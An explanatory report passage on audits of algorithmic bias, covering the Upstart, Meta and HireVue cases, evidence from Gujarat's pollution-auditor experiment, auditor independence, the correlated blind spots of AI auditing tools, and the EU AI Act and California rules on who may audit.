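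The monitor compared each group's approval rate with that of a reference group, which was non-Hispanic white applicants in the tests by race. A statistically significant gap with a ratio of the two rates below 0.90 triggered a search for a less discriminatory model. According to the third report from Relman Colfax (2022), the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021 and again in the first quarter of 2022. The public reports omit the exact ratios as commercially sensitive. Gaps in interest rates stayed within the monitor's limits, and the monitor found no evidence that any single input acted as a stand-in for race, sex or age. Upstart called the gap in approvals "an industry-wide challenge", as National Mortgage News reported in *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

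The search produced two alternatives worth discussing. Upstart measures prediction error in points on a confidential scale, where lower is better.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
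| Expected profit of lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how much extra error Upstart should accept in an alternative model. To measure error, Upstart splits its data into parts, trains the model on all but one and tests it on the part left out, repeating this for each part. The results vary from part to part, and from five parts the monitor calculated that Upstart's average error would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time. It argued that Upstart had already accepted this much uncertainty when it chose its own model, so an alternative within that range would serve the business equally well. Model 2 was within the range, but Model 4 was not.

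Upstart preferred to test both models on the same parts and measure the difference. A part that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so much of the noise cancels out, and even a small loss of accuracy can be statistically significant. The monitor answered that a real difference can still be too small to matter. In an experiment on older loans, a less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on loans from the period of the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the next quarter. The experiment provides modest support because it used a simplified model, and information from the later loans had leaked into the design of the less discriminatory one.

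Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, but it does not show how much accuracy the business needs. The monitor's range does not quite show that either, because it measures the noise in a test and narrows as the test grows. With 15 parts, the range would be about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have qualified. The estimated 3.6% fall in profit comes closer to showing how much accuracy the business needs, although it assumes that the existing model's predictions are correct.

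Upstart replaced Model 2 before its monitor, Relman Colfax, had finished the analysis, so Relman Colfax recommended a procedure for future versions. Upstart adopted most of it, including the improved tests before every update and the 0.90 trigger, but refused the accuracy range despite its promise in December 2020. It also planned to use its newest search technique mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80, because of the cost. The monitorship ended with the final report on 27 March 2024, without agreement on the range. Relman Colfax warned that a company that accepts only alternatives exactly as accurate as its own model will rarely adopt one, and that elaborate testing then risks becoming "window-dressing".

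A yearly audit, such as New York City requires for hiring tools, could have found the same ratios. It probably could not have changed how Upstart tests each update, because that change took repeated analyses and long discussions. But Relman Colfax could only make recommendations, and its argument for the accuracy range relied on what a court might require. One of the rules it cited is now in doubt because the US housing department has proposed to eliminate its regulation on disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center opposed the plan in *Comments to HUD on DI Proposal* (2026).

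### The review of Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's reviewer was backed by a court order but saw much less. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that the algorithms that decide who sees housing advertisements on Facebook discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta denied this but settled the case. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a system to make the audience that sees each housing advertisement more like the audience eligible to see it. Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees. The Justice Department had to consent to the choice, and anyone who had worked for either side on the case was ineligible.

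The system, which Meta launched in January 2023, measures who has seen an advertisement so far and adjusts the advertiser's bids to reach more of the groups it has under-served. The settlement calls the remaining gap "variance":

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |group's share of eligible impressions − group's share of this advertisement's impressions|

An impression is one showing of an advertisement. The eligible shares are each group's share of the impressions from all the advertisements that eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. If women account for 52% of those impressions but only 45% of the impressions of an advertisement for a flat, the shares for women and men each differ by 7 percentage points, and the variance by sex is ½ × (0.07 + 0.07), or 7%. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on what share of advertisements had to keep the variance within 10% and what share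 had to keep it within 5%.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024, for housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions.

| Measure | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

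Guidehouse calculated these percentages itself and got the same figures as Meta. But it worked from totals Meta supplied for each advertisement, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not its counts. Guidehouse also made up a set of users to test the method. It found, for example, that the random noise Meta adds to protect privacy can make some advertisements with few impressions look more balanced than they are. It concluded that none of its six observations changed the result.

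Outsiders found problems that this review could not. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought pairs of identical advertisements and ran one in each pair with Meta's system and the other without it. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. Guidehouse receives no cost information. The targets also count impressions rather than people, so Meta could meet them by repeatedly showing an advertisement to the same few users. An advertisement with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. The study shows that the settlement allows these shortcuts, but it does not show that Meta takes them. In the researchers' own tests, splitting an advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at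 a lower cost.

The four-month cycle still let the Justice Department respond to failures sooner than a yearly audit would have. If Guidehouse could not verify a report, Meta had to explain the likely cause and say how it would meet the targets in the next period. After two failures in a row, the parties could begin a formal dispute and eventually ask the court to impose a remedy. Guidehouse could withhold its verification, but it could not change the targets or order Meta to alter the system. Its review also covered only housing advertisements. Meta extended the system to employment and credit advertisements in October 2023, according to Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, but the settlement did not require anyone to check those.

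The settlement was set to run until 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports from Guidehouse. They cover January 2023 to August 2024, about half of the system's scheduled review period.

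## Who performs the audit and how independence affects credibility

Upstart and Meta both had a say in choosing the outside firms that reviewed them, so neither reviewer was fully independent. People want independent auditors because they expect the findings to be more accurate and the public to believe them more readily. But the public can disbelieve an accurate audit by a company's own staff and trust a careless one by a respected firm.

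### Six kinds of auditor

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3, and they also grade auditors from 0 to 3 by who controls them. People who review their own work get a 0. A second team in the same organisation and reporting line gets a 1, and a separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays gets a 2. An auditor gets a 3 only if someone other than the audited company appoints and pays them and they have enforceable rights of access.

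| Auditor | Grade | Access | Expertise | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development team | 0 | Everything | Knows the system best but shares the assumptions behind it | Can change the system directly |
| Internal audit unit | 1 | Usually everything | Knows the company and its records | As much as management allows |
| Firm the developer pays | 2 | Whatever the contract allows | Has seen other companies' systems | Usually limited to recommendations |
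| Firm that someone else appoints and pays | 3, if access is enforceable | Whatever a law or court secures | Has seen other companies' systems | Works through whoever made the appointment |
| Public auditor, such as a regulator | 3, if access is enforceable | Legal powers to demand records | Strong on the law, often short of AI specialists | Orders and penalties |
| Outside researchers and journalists | None fits | Public data, test queries and other people's records | Often strong on methods, weaker on how the company works | Publicity |

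Researchers and journalists fall outside the scale because the audited company neither appoints nor pays them, but they cannot compel it to give them access. They have still produced some of the best-known findings. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, showed that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than White defendants. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls audits by researchers and civil society vital, partly for this reason.

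Different kinds of auditor can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Academics found the fault in the health-care algorithm that predicted cost, but only regulators could order the company to justify the algorithm or stop using it.

The best data on how auditors work comes from *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), for which Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing. They interviewed 10 leading figures and received 152 replies to a survey, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Among outside auditors, 58% of the 12 working under contract and 50% of the 16 without a contract lacked the access they needed to data or technical details. None of the 11 internal auditors did. These groups are too small for the gap between 58% and 50% to mean much. The contrast with the internal auditors is more convincing, and it suggests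 that a contract does not guarantee adequate access.

Auditors of all kinds had trouble getting companies to act. Of the 43 who answered, 65% lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 53% lacked the power to require changes before release. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the company never made.

A company also cannot assume that an auditor will examine how it built the system. Over three-quarters of the auditors tested accuracy or fairness on data, but only about half examined the engineering process. When asked whether bias audits should focus on outcomes and treat the code and methods as unimportant, 74% of all respondents disagreed, but only 33% of internal auditors and 38% of outsiders without a contract did. Those two percentages represent about four people each, but they are a reason to require a process audit in the contract.

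### Five ways to control an auditor

A grade of 2 applies both to Guidehouse, which worked under a court-approved settlement, and to a consultant whom the developer can dismiss at any time. It is more informative to ask separately who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who grants access and who controls publication.

A developer who selects and pays the auditor can look for a lenient one, and auditors know this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want contracts to rule out any link between the fee and the findings. They add that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still believe the next contract depends on a favourable report.

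A developer who sets the scope of an audit can get a favorable report even from an honest auditor, by choosing questions that are unlikely to reveal bias.

Control over access affects independence more slowly. Developers can usually decide whether an evaluator sees their next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their conclusions to stay on good terms with them. Even an academic who takes no money from the company can feel this pressure.

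Auditors can also depend on someone other than the developer. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from control of the computers, data, money and model access it requires. They studied documents from 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled only the design had partial independence at most. In a joint international test of AI agents in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and the published record does not show Kenya running any models.

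An auditor may design excellent tests for a tool that screens job applicants but have to run them through an account that the vendor provides. If the vendor closes the account after a surprising result, the auditor can't repeat the test. Adan and colleagues say that free computing credits give an evaluator only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them, but they treat a grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts.

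Finally, a developer who controls publication can pay for a careful audit and then show the public only the most flattering sentence.

### The dispute over HireVue's audit

HireVue sells video interviews and tests to employers. In April and May 2020 it had one of its products audited by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The product was a ready-made assessment that used recorded answers and games to score early-career applicants on eight qualities, such as communication and dependability. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the employer rejected the lowest-ranked, and a person reviewed the rest.

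ORCAA warned in its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) that it had not carried out a comprehensive audit of HireVue's algorithms. It had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case, which was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. When HireVue (2021) announced the result, it called the same case "representative". It also quoted the main finding as "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The original sentence begins "The assessments", which refers to the ready-made product, but the bracketed company name makes the finding seem to cover everything HireVue sells.

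ORCAA did not examine HireVue's custom assessments, which can predict whatever an employer chooses, including performance review scores. If managers show favouritism in those reviews, the assessments could reproduce it. For the ready-made product, which ORCAA did examine, it checked whether the models predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, so an accurate model would have passed even if the reviewers were biased.

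Engler (2021), in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit and of putting the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. He also pointed out that ORCAA relied on documents and conversations and did not itself analyse HireVue's data or test its models. Appel (2021), in *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, sent readers to HireVue to download the report, so ORCAA gave them no easy way round HireVue's terms. O'Neil told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she could not demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me".

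The audit was still of some use. About 5% of videos contained too little to score, so HireVue sent them to human reviewers. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the share of videos sent to reviewers differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority applicants more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began to score those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos went to human reviewers. This does not show that the algorithm scores short answers fairly, and some applicants may have been better off with a human reviewer. ORCAA accepted HireVue's word that it had made the repairs.

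Better publication terms would have prevented most of the dispute. Engler wants auditors to control how their results are reported, with narrow exceptions for trade secrets that both sides agree on beforehand. Pymetrics, which made hiring tests, accepted terms closer to these in 2020. A contract could also let the auditor publicly correct a misleading summary, which ORCAA could have done here by quoting two sentences from its report.

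### Evidence that independence improves accuracy

The strongest evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator.

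The plants chose and paid their auditors. The system had strict formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

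The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and plants could not replace them.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
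3. Staff from independent engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not when.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely auditors matched the second measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

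Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

| Measure | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Second measurements of dust in the same range | 19% | 14% |
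| Extra share of readings within the limit in audits, compared with second measurements (all pollutants) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust, while the second measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had apparently invented numbers just low enough to pass. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the 39% in the table suggests that some auditors continued to distort their results.

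The improvement came from the conditions of the work, not from better auditors. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, with the same staff, skills and equipment, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit under the reformed system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system than at plants in the comparison group, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

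The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from independence, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and second measurements together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work well alone. A plant could bribe an auditor whose work nobody checks, and auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if the plant could replace them.

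Financial ratings provide some weaker evidence about the effect of payment alone. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. The comparison was not randomized, so the agencies may have differed in other ways.

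### What carries over from pollution to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that certificates, rotation and the threat of punishment did not make auditors honest when the plants they audited hired them and hardly anyone checked their work. An audit fee far below the cost of the work should also worry anyone who relies on the report.

A regulator could fairly easily make similar second measurements of selection rates. It could pick 20% of bias audits at random and have another auditor recalculate the impact ratios. An auditor who falsified five reports would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one rechecked. The second auditor would need to get the data directly from the system, because both auditors would get the same wrong answer if they worked from a log that the company had already edited. The engineering colleges in Gujarat similarly took their own samples at the plants.

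Much of a process audit depends on judgment rather than on a measurement like a pollution reading. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether managers' ratings are a reasonable label for a hiring tool, and paying a bonus when they agree would reward them for guessing each other's opinion. For such questions, it makes more sense to check whether the auditor read the records and reported them correctly.

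The plants in Gujarat also had reason to fear an accurate report. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of those that submitted audits had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. Makers of hiring tools rarely face anything comparable. Engler observes that companies do not fail because their algorithms discriminate, and that individual applicants struggle even to notice the discrimination. More accurate audits would therefore probably change AI companies' behaviour less than they changed the plants', unless regulators or customers acted on them.

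### Evidence that people believe independent auditors more

A direct test of how an auditor's independence affects credibility would show people the same findings under different auditors' names and compare how much they trust the findings. Evidence from real audits is less clear, and some of it suggests that openness matters more than who pays for the audit.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked people in the field to name the best auditors. Everyone named by more than one respondent had published at least one audit. O'Neil came first with nine mentions, although clients pay for her firm's audits. Rumman Chowdhury, with two mentions, had published work on bias in a Twitter system while employed at the company. The respondents evidently did not require auditors to be financially independent of the companies they audit.

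This evidence has weaknesses. Respondents could hardly praise audits they had never seen, so auditors who publish had an advantage, and most publish very little. Of the 43 asked to share their process, 7 linked to any documentation and 4 to results. Confidentiality agreements with clients often prevented auditors from sharing more. Also, two of the people respondents named, Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, were running the survey.

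Who pays the auditor sometimes affects whether people believe the audit. When pymetrics marketed an audit it had funded as "third-party", researchers objected in an open letter. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues before the experiment that the usual audits were unreliable, and the regulator reviewed them mostly as a formality. The plants under the reformed system then cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to take the new reports seriously. This is better evidence of belief than a survey answer, since cutting pollution costs money, but it again reflects the whole package of reforms rather than payment alone.

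An auditor's name can also make people believe more than the audit supports. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, an article in SHRM's trade publication for personnel managers, repeated both the "work as advertised" quotation and HireVue's description of the case as representative. It included HireVue's clarification that the audit was not comprehensive, but left out the auditor's warning against treating the case as typical.

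### The case for insiders

Some people prefer that companies audit themselves. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), the investor Kai-Fu Lee suggested that internal audits might be "better than regulations", and pointed to companies' environmental and social reports as a model. Internal auditors have access that outsiders lack, and they can act before a system is released.

Amazon's staff, for example, discovered that an experimental tool for assessing résumés was biased against women, and the company eventually abandoned it without outside pressure. But Amazon did not announce what it had found, and the public learned of it only in 2018, when Reuters reported it. Until then, other companies building similar tools could not learn from the mistake.

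The example also shows why outsiders struggle to rely on internal audits. They can't tell a company whose auditors found nothing from one whose auditors found a serious fault and kept quiet. Brundage and colleagues accept that internal audit units can have some independence from product teams, but consider it too little to give outsiders credible assurance. *Outsider Oversight* adds that the social and environmental audits Lee admired have their own conflicts of interest.

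Internal auditors' access helps only if the company wants to find problems. Meredith Whittaker, then at the research institute AI Now, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that company lawyers block internal audits so that the company can plausibly deny knowing about any harm. The head of internal audit at a social media company said the audit unit was safest inside the risk and compliance department, but that this was also the worst place for it because engineers hate working with that department. A unit closer to the engineers would hear more from them but find it harder to overrule them.

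It seems best for insiders to look for faults throughout development and for outsiders to verify any claim the public is meant to rely on. The outsiders can rerun a random sample of the internal tests rather than repeat all the work, and check whether management saw the unfavourable results.

### Safeguards for outside auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for audits of safety and security at the most advanced AI developers, and most of these safeguards would also suit a bias audit. Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, and those organisations would benefit if demand for audits grew.

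Assigning auditors prevents companies from choosing a lenient one. Gujarat could assign them at random because any certified team could measure dust. An expert on credit models may know little about speech recognition, so a body that assigns AI auditors would first have to identify those qualified to audit each system, then choose among them at random.

Pooled payment removes the auditor's dependence on a single client. The money could come from an industry levy, a regulator's fund, business customers or insurers. Brundage and colleagues find insurers promising because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. This incentive may be weak for bias, since an insurer pays only if somebody makes a claim, and rejected applicants seldom know enough to make one. Brundage and colleagues say evidence on these arrangements is limited and do not recommend any of them in particular.

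If the developer continues to pay, Engler wants it to pay in full before it sees the results and to have no other business with the auditor. HireVue might not have met the second condition, because it announced that it would continue working with ORCAA to improve its products. Other professions also limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. Auditors who specialise in the few leading AI companies would struggle to meet such a limit, but auditors of hiring tools have many more possible clients.

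The easiest safeguard is for an auditor to disclose its financial ties to the company, the terms of the contract and any restrictions on what it may report. Readers can then judge how much weight to give the findings, although any conflict of interest remains. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst about anything a company withholds without a good reason, as financial auditors may already do.

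A cooling-off period stops people from moving straight from a company to its auditor, or the other way round. An engineer who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to audit it leniently. But few people have the necessary skills, and many of them recently worked for AI developers. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees advise on narrow technical questions but not lead the audit, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company.

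An oversight board for AI auditors could set standards, inspect finished audits and ban careless auditors. The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Engler, however, thinks that board has made little use of its powers and has had an uncertain effect. He would also make AI auditors liable for negligence, as accountants are.

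Gujarat's experience suggests prioritizing the assignment of auditors, adequate fees and random rechecks, since the state already required qualifications and rotation and could ban auditors. A company that commissions a voluntary audit cannot set up an oversight board, but it can pay in advance, give up control over publication and let an outside body choose from several qualified auditors.

### When AI tools do the auditing

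Auditors increasingly use AI tools to read documents, write test cases and judge results. These tools can have the same biases as the system being audited, even if the auditor is otherwise independent of the company. Suppose a screening tool runs on a language model that gives lower marks to applicants who write in a certain dialect, and the auditor uses another AI tool to check whether the rejected answers really were worse. If that tool runs on the same language model, it may also give the dialect lower marks, and the auditor will take its agreement as confirmation.

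Ghanem and Al-Bander describe this with a formula for the probability that the system and the auditor's tool both miss a fault:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each one misses the fault, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.2, the formula gives these results.

| Correlation | Both miss the fault | Auditor's tool catches a fault the system missed |
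|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 20% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.5 between the tool's misses and the system's halves the auditor's chance of catching a fault that the system missed. Testing the tool on its own would not reveal this, because it misses 20% of faults in every row.

Adding more tools of the same kind helps little. A set of n tools with a pairwise correlation of ρ is worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten tools are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. Those judges were grading text, so the figure may differ for audits, but the result suggests that buying tools from several vendors isn't enough to make them independent.

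Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different kinds of audit would find and report. An internal team whose AI tool belongs to the same model family as the audited system would report 5.9% of the faults that the system missed and that left a trace in the provider's logs. An outside firm with a tool from that family would report at least 8.9% of each type of fault, and an internal team with unrelated tools and protected records would report at least 51.6%. On these numbers, changing the tools matters more than hiring an outside firm.

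All these percentages come from a model with assumed values, not from measurements of real audits. The 5.9%, for instance, assumes that 90% of the tool's misses have a cause the tool shares with the system, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. With other plausible values, the figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also ignores false alarms and any testing that the human auditors do themselves.

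The practical advice doesn't depend on the exact numbers. An auditor should find out which language model the audited system runs on and choose tools built on a different one. If the vendor won't disclose the model, Ghanem and Al-Bander would not let the auditor claim that the tools are independent. Ordinary code, which has no learned preferences, can calculate selection rates and compare files. Human auditors should recheck a sample of the AI tool's judgements, including cases where it found nothing wrong. A named person with the authority to withhold approval should sign the final opinion.

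## Laws and standards on who may audit

Lawmakers have seldom decided who may sign an audit opinion or whether a company needs one. New York City is an exception because it requires an independent auditor to check hiring tools for bias every year. For a company that sells a tool to screen job applicants, the other main rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Is an audit compulsory? | Who may do it? | Which records must someone keep? | Who sees the result? |
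|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An assessment is, from 2 December 2027 | The company itself | Technical documentation for ten years; automatic logs for at least six months | Authorities; customers get instructions for use |
| California's AB 1405 | No | Among outsiders, only registered auditors, from 2029 | The auditor keeps the report and evidence for ten years | The audited company |
| California's SB 813 | No | Anyone, but the state will designate some verifiers as expert | Verifiers keep whatever they redact from documents for five years | No duty to publish audit results |
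| Colorado's SB 26-189 | No | No rule | Companies that use the tool keep records for three years | Applicants get an explanation of their own decision |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | No | A certification body | The records that the company's management system calls for | The company, which may advertise its certificate |

### What the EU AI Act requires of a provider

The EU AI Act sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, which include tools for selecting job applicants. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, is called a deployer.

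Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. Older guides give the previous start date of August 2026. Hiring tools and the other uses listed in the Act's third annex now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028. In the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators wrote that late technical standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

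Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the full amended text. The article on data governance requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Their procedures must also cover where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This last requirement is especially useful to a process auditor, because a company that trains its screening tool on managers' ratings has to state what it assumes the ratings measure, and the auditor can then ask for evidence.

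The Act sets no numerical limit like the four-fifths rule. Before release, providers must test a system against measures and thresholds they fixed beforehand. They choose the definition of bias themselves, but must do so before they see the results. The maker of the tool that selected 30% of group A and 21% of group B could choose to test only whether the selected applicants in both groups are equally good, and the tool would pass.

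The provider must write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. It must include the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, the origin and labelling of the data, and signed and dated test reports. This covers much of what an auditor would request. The list does not expressly include models that the team trained and rejected, although those can show that the company passed over a less biased tool. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may use a simplified form, so an auditor could find less detail at a start-up.

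High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. This may be too short for monitoring small groups, since an auditor who guards against false alarms can need nine months of decisions to detect a gap. If the provider deleted its logs after six months, it would meet the legal minimum, but the auditor would be missing a third of the records needed.

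Authorities can demand the technical documentation, but the public has no general right to see it. Deployers receive instructions for use, which must describe the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. An employer should ask for the group figures before buying, because the provider may decide that they are not appropriate and leave them out.

### Using sensitive data to detect bias

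A company must know or estimate applicants' ethnicity to compare how it treats ethnic groups. EU data protection law generally forbids processing this information, along with data on health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Age and sex are not on the list, so there are fewer obstacles to testing for bias against older applicants or women.

Article 4a of the amended Act allows an exception when sensitive data is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The company has to meet all of these conditions:

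1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The company limits reuse of the data and protects it, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
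6. The company records why it needed the data and why nothing else would have worked.

Read literally, the fourth condition keeps an outside auditor away from the data needed to test for ethnic bias. A company might argue that an auditor who handles the data on its instructions does not count as another party, but such an auditor is barely independent. It is safer for the auditor to write the test, watch the company's staff run it and take away only the totals.

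The fifth condition makes tests harder to repeat. If the company corrects a bias in May and deletes the data, an auditor who doubts the correction in November cannot rerun the original comparison. The company should let the auditor verify the correction before deleting the data.

The exception originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extended it to deployers and to the makers and users of other AI systems, since an employer can use a fair tool in a way that introduces bias. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the European Commission had wanted to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to merely necessary, but the Parliament and the Council restored the stricter wording. The extension allows these companies to look for bias but does not require them to.

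### Which systems the provider may assess itself

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which is meant to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The third annex lists eight areas of use. The provider does the assessment alone in seven of them: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice.

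In a self-assessment, the provider checks its quality management system against the Act, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that it developed and monitors the system as the documents describe. This is a form of process review that doesn't require anyone from outside the company. It would score a 0 or a 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of auditor independence, and Diakopoulos would call it assurance if the product team did it. So even after December 2027, a company can lawfully sell a hiring tool in the EU that no independent auditor has examined.

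In the remaining area, biometrics such as facial recognition, a provider may assess itself if it has fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. The provider can normally choose any notified body, but if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor does the assessment instead. Products with their own safety rules follow the procedure in those rules, which for many medical devices already includes a notified body.

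The Omnibus made outside assessment more independent for some systems supervised by the Commission's AI Office, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the published EU text, the Commission assigns a notified body when such a system needs an outside assessment, but the provider still pays that body directly. In Gujarat, the researchers both assigned the auditors and paid them from a central fund. The EU has therefore adopted only the assignment half of that reform, and it will probably apply to a small number of systems.

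A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count if the provider described them in its first assessment. A screening tool could therefore retrain itself every month within the described limits and never need a second assessment, even if its impact ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.70. The provider would have to detect the drop through the monitoring it must do after release.

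The practical argument for self-assessment is that notified bodies with the right skills are scarce, so providers would have to queue for them if outside assessment were compulsory. The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven areas later without a new law. It must first consider whether enough notified bodies exist and how well self-assessment has prevented harm. For the second question, the Commission will need evidence from someone other than the providers.

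### California's register of auditors

Two California laws on AI auditing entered the statute book on 9 September 2026. Neither obliges a company to commission an audit.

California's AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, which describes a process audit fairly well. It may not include an outsider's audit that only compares selection rates. The law may also exclude journalists and academics with no client, because it defines an auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party.

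To register, auditors list the state laws they audit under and any certifications they hold. They also submit their standard procedure and explain the basis for any claim that it is accurate. They don't have to pass an examination, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

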